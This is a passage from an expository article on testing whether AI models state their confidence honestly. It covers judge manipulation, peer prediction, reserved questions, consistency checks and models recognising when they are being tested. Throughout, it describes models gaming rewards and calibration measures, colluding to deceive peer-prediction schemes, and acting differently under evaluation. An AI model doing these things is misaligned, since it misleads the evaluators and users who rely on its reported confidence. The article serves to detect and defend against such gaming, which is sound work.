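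Models can learn to do this without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer trains a model with the reward from RLCR. When the judge accepts an answer with probability c and the model states c as its confidence, the reward averages c². An honest attempt with a 50% chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.25 on average, while a wrong but persuasive answer that the judge accepts 70% of the time earns 0.49. The model learns to give the wrong answer with 70% confidence, and it looks perfectly calibrated when measured against the judge's verdicts.

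*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on pairs of answers from a deliberately difficult set. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% of verdicts from the MiniMax models. Bias from harmless, generic padding was 0.55 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Better judges are harder to sway, but a difference of a few points between two systems could still come from padding.

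An average can also hide the effect of manipulation. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) inserted manipulative content into papers and measured how much the scores from several AI review systems changed. The system with the smallest average change still had large swings on individual papers, with a standard deviation of 1.85 points in its own scores. Another system seemed resistant, but probably only because it gave nearly every paper a score between 4 and 6. An evaluator should therefore report the spread of the changes and check that the judge can tell good answers from bad ones.

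### Safeguards for AI judges

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority verdict is right 94% of the time. In the model Yang and colleagues use, this falls to about 81% if the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.7. When they asked the same judge repeatedly, they found correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax and above 0.94 for Qwen3. Five votes from Qwen3-1.7B raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing judges from different families also helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. The evaluator should measure how often the judges make the same mistakes on questions with known answers, and add judges whose errors differ.

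Human spot checks can find mistakes that all the judges share. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends comparing AI verdicts with human labels on a representative sample and never relying on an AI judge alone for high-stakes decisions. If 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, checking 60 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer.

The checks can also correct the score. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of a model's answers, and people find that 8% of the accepted answers are wrong and 3% of the rejected ones are right. The model's accuracy is then about 0.70 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.03, or 65%. The evaluator should calculate this correction separately for each model, because a model trained to please the judge will have more wrong answers among its accepted answers.

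The judge should not know who wrote an answer. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), models rank anonymous answers, including their own, which are shown in random order. A model could still recognise its own style, so it is safer to ignore its vote on its own answers.

Judges should not know the consequences of their verdicts either. *Context Over Content* (2026) told three AI judges that if the model under test scored low, it would be retrained or shut down. Across 18,240 judgments, the judges graded the same answers more leniently when told this. In the worst case, their detection of unsafe content fell by 9.8 percentage points, a relative drop of 30%. Their written reasoning never mentioned the consequences, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

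### Scoring reports against other reports

Some questions have no available answer to score reports against, such as whether a long argument is sound or which of two policies would have worked better. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, instead scores each person's report by how well it predicts another person's.

Suppose two reviewers judge a claim that nobody can check. Half of such claims are true, and each reviewer's private impression is right 80% of the time, independently of the other's. A reviewer who thinks the claim is true should expect the other to think it is true with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she thinks it is false, she should expect the other to think it is true with probability 0.32. The organiser therefore treats the report "true" as a forecast of 0.68 that the other reviewer will say "true", and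 the report "false" as a forecast of 0.32. The organiser then uses the Brier score to compare this forecast with the other reviewer's actual report.

| Behaviour | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| Honest, with an honest partner | 0.22 |
| Lying, with an honest partner | 0.35 |
| Both always say "true" | 0.10 |

Peer prediction takes into account how common each answer is, which makes honesty the best response to an honest partner. Paying reviewers just to agree would not always achieve this. If 90% of claims are true, a reviewer who thinks a claim is false should still expect the other to say "true" 62% of the time, so she would say "true" as well.

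The last row shows the method's main weakness. Two reviewers who agree to say "true" every time get a better score than two honest ones, and the organiser learns nothing. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that uninformative equilibria like this one can give scores at least as high as honesty does. The original method also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed, and that one person's impression carries information about another's.

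Later methods compare reports across many questions. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) rewards pairs of models using a table of how often they give each combination of answers. For yes-or-no questions, the measure is the product of the two agreement frequencies minus the product of the two disagreement frequencies. In the example above, honest reviewers get 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09, and reviewers who always say "true" get 0.

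Reviewers can still defeat this by coordinating. If both say "true" whenever a claim has an even number of words, and half of the claims do, they agree every time and get 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Language models trained on similar data might share such patterns without coordinating.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) extends peer prediction to rankings, such as reviewers' rankings of conference papers. The method rewards two people for each pair of items they put in the same order. Part of the guarantee covers only strategies that ignore the items' labels. Reviewers who all rank papers alphabetically would agree perfectly, so an organiser should relabel the papers at random, separately for each reviewer.

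### Trials with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to written answers. A small language model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading another model's answer. The second model's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later estimate to the earlier one. If its answer raises the probability from 20% to 50%, for example, the score is ln 2.5, or about 0.92.

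Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Retraining with verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. Ordinary AI judges did worse than chance at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the model was more than 100 times the expert's size. They suggest that a weak expert relies heavily on the other model's answer because it can't solve the problem alone, so a misleading answer does more damage to its prediction.

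The results depend greatly on the choice of expert. With a 500-million-parameter expert, the correlation between a response's score and its correctness was 0.19. With a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. An ordinary judge of that size reached 0.24. The results also depend on the subject. Across mathematical fields, average scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy, but in the humanities it was only 0.02.

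Coordinated deception was also a problem. In one test with four participants, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones when at least half of the group was deceptive. A much smaller expert was more resistant to this, but not reliably so when three of the four participants were deceptive. The theorems do not cover collusion.

An organiser who uses peer prediction needs some questions with known answers, both to choose the expert and to check that high scores go to correct answers. If people can verify even one answer in ten, a random audit is safer. The organiser collects all the reports first, then randomly draws the questions to verify and applies a proper score to those alone. Participants then get the best expected score on every question by reporting their honest confidence, and they earn nothing for agreeing with each other. However, 1,000 questions provide only 100 scored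 forecasts, so the results are much noisier.

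## Testing for manipulation

Some gaming can get past a proper score, fixed questions and reliable grading, so an evaluator also needs tests to detect it. These tests can show that a score is better than the party's knowledge justifies, but they seldom show whether anyone inflated it on purpose.

### Paired measures

The easiest test is to publish both a figure that an exploit improves and one that it makes worse. For example, a model that declines more questions makes fewer errors but also gives fewer right answers.

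| Exploit | Figure it flatters | Figure that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Constant forecasts | Calibration error | Informativeness, or the Brier score next to an informed rival's |
| Excess abstention | Hallucination rate | Share of all questions answered correctly |
| Deliberate errors | Calibration error and Brier score | Accuracy at each level of difficulty, next to a version trained only for correctness |
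| Extremising | Chance of finishing first | Calibration of forecasts near 0 and 1 |
| Question selection | Average score | Score on the full set, with skipped questions counted as forecasts of 50% |
| Blanket hedging | Share of errors that carry a hedge | Difference in accuracy between hedged and plain claims |

No pair of metrics guards against every exploit. Calibration error and the Brier score work well together against constant forecasts, but deliberate errors improve both. The evaluator should therefore check that each exploit the rules allow makes at least one published metric worse. The evaluator should also report the metrics separately, because in a weighted index a gain on one can offset a loss on another.

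A pattern that suggests manipulation can have an innocent cause. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared two measures of confidence for five small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions: the model's stated confidence, after recalibration, and how often ten sampled answers agreed.

| Measure | Calibration error | Informativeness | Brier score |
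|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had half the calibration error but was also half as informative. The recalibrated values stayed close to the base rate, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set they never went above 50%. Nobody was gaming the calibration measure, but someone doing so with near-constant forecasts would produce similar results. A user can still see from the two figures together that the stated confidence is of limited use.

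### Reserved questions

A developer can train a model on published questions, or adjust its instructions until it does well on them. To detect this, the evaluator keeps a random subset of the questions private and compares the model's scores on the public and private questions. A model that does much better on the public questions has probably benefited from its developer's access to them.

When Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of *AA-Omniscience*, it compared the net scores of 86 models on public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. This rules out widespread gains from the questions being public. If a quarter of the models had gained 8 points each, the average difference would have risen by 2 points. The public and private questions also seem about equally hard, so a large gap between a later model's two scores would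 be a warning sign of manipulation.

However, the averages could hide cheating by a single model. If one model had gained 10 points, the mean difference would have risen by only 0.12 points. The evaluator therefore has to check each model separately, but the individual differences are noisy. In the original version, Artificial Analysis published 600 of its 6,000 questions. For a model that gets 68% right and 22% wrong, the net score on 600 questions has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so a gain of 5 points could easily be due to chance.

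The comparison also dates from the launch, when developers had had little time to train on any questions newly added to the public part. The evaluator should repeat it for each new model.

Reserved questions can't reveal exploits that work equally well on questions nobody has seen. A model that declines nearly everything gets the same low hallucination rate on the reserved questions as on the public ones. Reserved questions may also leak, because an evaluator who tests a model on the developer's servers sends the questions there. To limit this risk, the evaluator can run the model on its own machines, get a binding promise that the developer won't keep the questions, or retire the questions after a few uses.

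### Consistency checks

Before any outcome is known, an evaluator can check whether a forecaster's probabilities for related events are consistent. If the forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one forecast is wrong.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, automated ten such checks. Another language model generates related questions, the forecaster answers each one separately, and a program measures the inconsistency. It treats the forecasts as market prices and computes the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. If p is the forecast for an event and q the forecast for its opposite, that profit is

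−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The inconsistency score is zero when p and q, the forecast probabilities that an event will and won't happen, add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues use as the threshold for failing. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also 0.1 away from 1, but those forecasts score 0.057 because the same gap counts for more near 0 and 1.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this check on 58% of the pairs drawn from forecasting sites. Among the forecasters tested, those with more violations tended to have worse Brier scores, but this depended on the check. For the rule that the probability of A and B equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A, the correlation was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. With all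 ten checks combined, they were 0.62 and 0.49, only slightly higher than the correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 between Brier scores and the models' error rates on a general knowledge test. A second way of measuring violations gave higher correlations, 0.85 and 0.66.

A forecaster that always says 50% passes seven of the ten checks. It fails only those that require multiplying probabilities or splitting an event into parts. For instance, if it gives A a probability of 0.5 and B given A a probability of 0.5, it should give A and B together 0.25, but it says 0.5 again. An evaluator who wants to catch constant forecasts should rely on the checks it fails.

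Consistent forecasts can still be wrong or dishonest. Someone can believe that a fair coin has a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of tails. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can report 90% for the event and 10% for its opposite.

Checks with three or more outcomes make this kind of extremising harder. Suppose a program replaces every belief p with p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). Beliefs of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.845 and 0.155, which still add up to 1. But if three candidates have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the reports are 0.50, 0.155 and 0.059, which add up to only 0.71. A program could still avoid detection by rescaling its reports so that they add up to 1.

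Developers can also train or adjust a system to pass consistency checks. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates related questions and revises its answers to make them more consistent. Its consistency improved on the checks they had used, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved. The evaluator should therefore draw the checks at random from a large set, and ask related questions in separate conversations so the system can't adjust its answers to match.

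Failures are common among honest forecasters too, so a high rate should prompt a closer look, not an accusation.

### Asking the same question again

People remember their earlier answers, but an evaluator can ask a language model the same question many times in fresh conversations, changing the wording, the stakes or the response format each time. The model's confidence should stay about the same throughout, though higher stakes should change whether it answers. If its confidence varies a lot, a developer could choose the prompt that gives the most flattering figure.

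Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence in three forms: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. They had decided beforehand that each pair of forms should correlate at 0.60 or higher. The correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25.

The models stated a confidence of 90% or more for 87% of the answers, but passed on 27% of those when given the choice. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2, so a model that was 90% sure should have expected 0.7 points from answering. The low correlations are partly due to the stated confidences varying so little, which tends to weaken correlations.

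Larger models give more stable confidence ratings. In *Look It Up* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet rated their confidence on 100 questions under two wordings, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models with up to 32 billion parameters were less stable, especially when the prompt offered a choice of verbal labels. The rating scale also matters. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models asked for a number from 0 to 100 mostly pick from a few round numbers, and that a scale from 0 to 20 gives better information.

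An evaluator can vary the stakes by describing the same decision in several ways. Moon, for example, stated a 75% threshold both as a penalty of 3 points for wrong answers and as a reward of 0.75 points for abstaining. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) did this for decisions such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They told the model that it should act if the probability was above 33%, that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or that acting was a bet that would win 2 points or lose 1. Anyone who simply maximises the expected score would make the same decisions under all three descriptions.

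Of the three models Smolin and Wilder show in detail, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came close to the stated threshold however the decision was described. The confidence at which the other two, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B, acted varied with the description. Weaker models often required more confidence before acting when the decision was described as a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion, so it isn't necessarily an error.

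A model may also behave the same way whatever the stakes. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), eleven leading models almost never abstained, whether the stated penalty for a wrong answer was 1 point or 100.

Passing these tests proves little by itself. A model that says 90% every time is perfectly stable.

### Comparing stated confidence with other evidence

An evaluator can also compare a model's stated confidence with other signs of its confidence, the simplest of which is repeated sampling. If a model states 95% confidence in an answer but gives that answer in only four of ten attempts, the stated confidence is hard to believe. Consistent answers are weaker evidence in its favor, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

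Another sign is the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. Developers and anyone with the model's weights can read this directly. It depends heavily on the text before the answer, though it may seem more trustworthy than a stated number. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five open models on four sets of questions and measured the probability of those answers after different prompts. The average was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence.

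Changing the prompt moved the gap in calibration error between stated and internal confidence by 0.29 on average, about as much as the original gap of 0.30. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, it reversed whether stated or internal confidence was better calibrated. An evaluator who uses this gap to accuse a model of overstating its confidence should therefore show that the result holds under several prompts.

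A third test compares a model's choices with its stated confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* measures how often a model's decision to answer or abstain is the best one given the confidence it states. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more for wrong answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest at 62%, despite a calibration error of 0.73. DeepSeek V3.2 in thinking mode scored lowest at 12%, although its calibration error of 0.47 was the lowest of the ten models. Overconfidence helps on this measure because a model that always claims 95% confidence and never abstains is acting consistently with its stated confidence at any penalty up to 19.

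In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, models answered a question and stated their confidence, then later saw their answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. So a model's stated confidence can match its choices because both reflect its readiness to commit to an answer, which may have little to do with whether the answer is right.

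Confident or doubtful language in a prompt can also sway a model's choices. In *Nudgeability* (2026), it changed how often models answered a problem themselves instead of delegating it, by more than 60 percentage points in the largest cases. The problems on which models switched had little to do with which ones they could solve unaided. The evaluator should keep such language out of the prompts.

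A more revealing test is whether the model's choices contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. Suppose a model says that each of 100 patients has a 50% chance of being ill, then recommends treatment for 50 of them. If 40 of those 50 are ill, but only 10 of the others, the model can tell the two groups apart, but its stated probabilities don't show it. Someone who saw its choices could forecast 80% for the first group and 20% for the second, improving the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16.

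Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed this test in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* and applied it to four models on four medical tasks. They asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decision contained information about the patient's condition that the stated probability did not. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the condition by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5% or 6% for DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5.

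A small amount of extra information may be due to rounding. If a model rounds both 0.66 and 0.74 to 0.7, its decisions can still reflect the difference. So the test can detect withheld information without showing that the model withheld it deliberately.

Passing doesn't prove honesty either, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge. If a model exaggerates every probability by the same formula, so that 0.7 always becomes 0.85, its reports still contain all of its information and it passes. An ordinary calibration test would detect that exaggeration but can miss withheld information, so the two tests complement each other.

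### How many forecasts a test needs

Suppose a forecaster says 90% for events that really happen 80% of the time. The standard test, which *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) describes as textbook material, compares the number of events that happened with the number expected. Let a be the stated probability and b the true frequency. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test that wrongly fails 5% of honest forecasters, the evaluator needs about

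n = [1.96√(a(1 − a)) + 0.84√(b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

forecasts. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, this is (0.588 + 0.336)²/0.01, or about 85.

If the evaluator tests 100 honest forecasters this way at the 5% level, about five will fail by chance. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) warns that calibration tests have to account for this. The evaluator can divide the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 2.81 for ten parties and 3.48 for a hundred.

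| True frequency of events called 90% | One party | 10 parties | 100 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85 | 140 | 190 |
| 85% | 315 | 520 | 725 |
| 88% | 1,860 | 3,110 | 4,340 |

These are the approximate numbers of 90% forecasts needed from each party. A forecaster who says 90% on one question in ten must answer about 850 questions to produce 85 such forecasts. The evaluator must also count each confidence level as a separate test, so testing ten levels for each of ten parties requires the numbers in the last column.

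Related questions provide less information than independent ones. If questions come in groups of five and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the numbers in the table grow by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so 85 forecasts become about 190.

Testers can use fewer forecasts by screening everybody with 85 and then giving 85 new ones to those who fail. Out of 100 honest parties, an average of only 0.25 would fail both times. But the two tests would have only a 64% chance of catching a forecaster whose 90% forecasts come true 80% of the time.

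Collecting more forecasts doesn't reveal errors that cancel out within a bin, so *T-Cal* (2022) uses narrower bins as the number of forecasts grows. Small errors can be very hard to detect even when they don't cancel out. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025) reports simulations in which a classical test detected a small miscalibration only about 60% of the time with 50,000 cases.

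A forecaster who passes the test may still be miscalibrated. The evaluator should publish the observed frequency with its margin of error, which is about 8.5 points either way if 80% of 85 forecasts came true.

### Systems that recognise a test

All these tests assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 conversation records and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test record as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, where chance is 50%. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

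These figures may overstate what models notice unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. The test records also contained more short questions and the real ones more coding sessions, so models may have identified some records by the type of task. But other evidence also suggests that models can tell tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal signals distinguish test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later.

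A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises recent work with mixed results. In 2025 researchers trained a model to behave differently whenever it recognised a test, which shows that recognition can change behaviour. But a 2026 study found that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are being tested. An outside evaluator also declined to issue an assessment of one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

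Most of this evidence concerns safety-related behaviour, so it is unclear how much recognising a test affects stated confidence, but it could hide overconfidence. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and its stated confidence is 70% when it recognises a test but 90% otherwise. Its calibration error is zero in every test and 0.20 in real use. Neither adding more questions nor using reserved ones would reveal this, because they all look like test questions.

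The evaluator can ask the model the same questions twice, once in the usual test format and once inside a realistic request, such as an email from someone who needs the answer for work. If the model's confidence differs, it may be responding to signs that it is being tested, or to the change in wording. The evaluator should therefore check whether its confidence differs as much between two realistic versions of the same questions.

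Tests are better when they include real conversations where possible. On OpenAI's alignment blog, Li and colleagues describe a method that takes a real conversation, removes the last reply and has the model under test write a new one. With users' permission, an evaluator could collect the confidence models state in such replies and score the claims that people can check. Until somebody does this, a published calibration error describes only how the model behaves in tests.

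### What to fix in advance

Each test involves choices that can change the result. Kim and Kang compared three prompts for reading internal confidence, two ways of combining word probabilities, three rules for marking answers and four calibration measures. These choices allow 72 versions of the comparison, and a developer who saw them all could publish only the best result. To prevent this, the evaluator should deposit a plan with an independent, timestamped registry before the first run. The plan should name the main measure, the exact prompts, the number of questions and the result that would count as a failure.

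The evaluator should also state which answers it will leave out. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on all 100 questions, but in a form the evaluator can't read on the hardest 20. It gets 72 of the 80 easier questions right and 10 of the hardest 20. If the evaluator drops the hardest 20, the model looks perfectly calibrated, although its accuracy across all 100 is 82%. Unreadable answers are common. Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which a model gave a readable answer to all 16 of their prompts. On one task, this kept all the cases for GPT-5.6 Terra but only 63% for Llama 3.1 70B. A safer rule is to ask once more and, if the confidence is still missing, count it as 100%, which penalises the model whenever that answer is wrong.

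Ghosh and colleagues show how registration can work. They registered five hypotheses, of which two proved false, one had no support and one had partial support. They couldn't test the fifth because one model used only two of the five confidence labels, and their rules required at least three. This left no answers to compare, so their software skipped the test instead of reporting a misleading rate of 0%. When another registered test gave a borderline result, they ran a finer analysis and labelled it as a follow-up.

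The registered plan also included a check on the grading. People agreed with 97.5% of the automated marks overall, above the required 95%, but with only 90% of those from one of the four grading methods. The required agreement rate should therefore apply to each method separately.

The evaluator also needs a log of every run, including failed and abandoned ones, with the date, the model version and the settings. Developers could leave runs out of a log they keep themselves. If the evaluator releases the private questions only through its own server, the server can record each request. The evaluator cannot log what a developer does in private with public questions, so claims based on those questions deserve less trust.

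Someone outside the developer's company should be able to repeat the test. They need the exact model version, the prompts, the raw answers and the marks, and for some tests the model's internal probabilities. Kim and Kang released their code, prompts, labels and outputs, so others can recalculate their results with different choices. The outside tester should also write some new wordings of the prompts and new consistency checks after the developer has frozen the model, so that nobody can train it to pass them.
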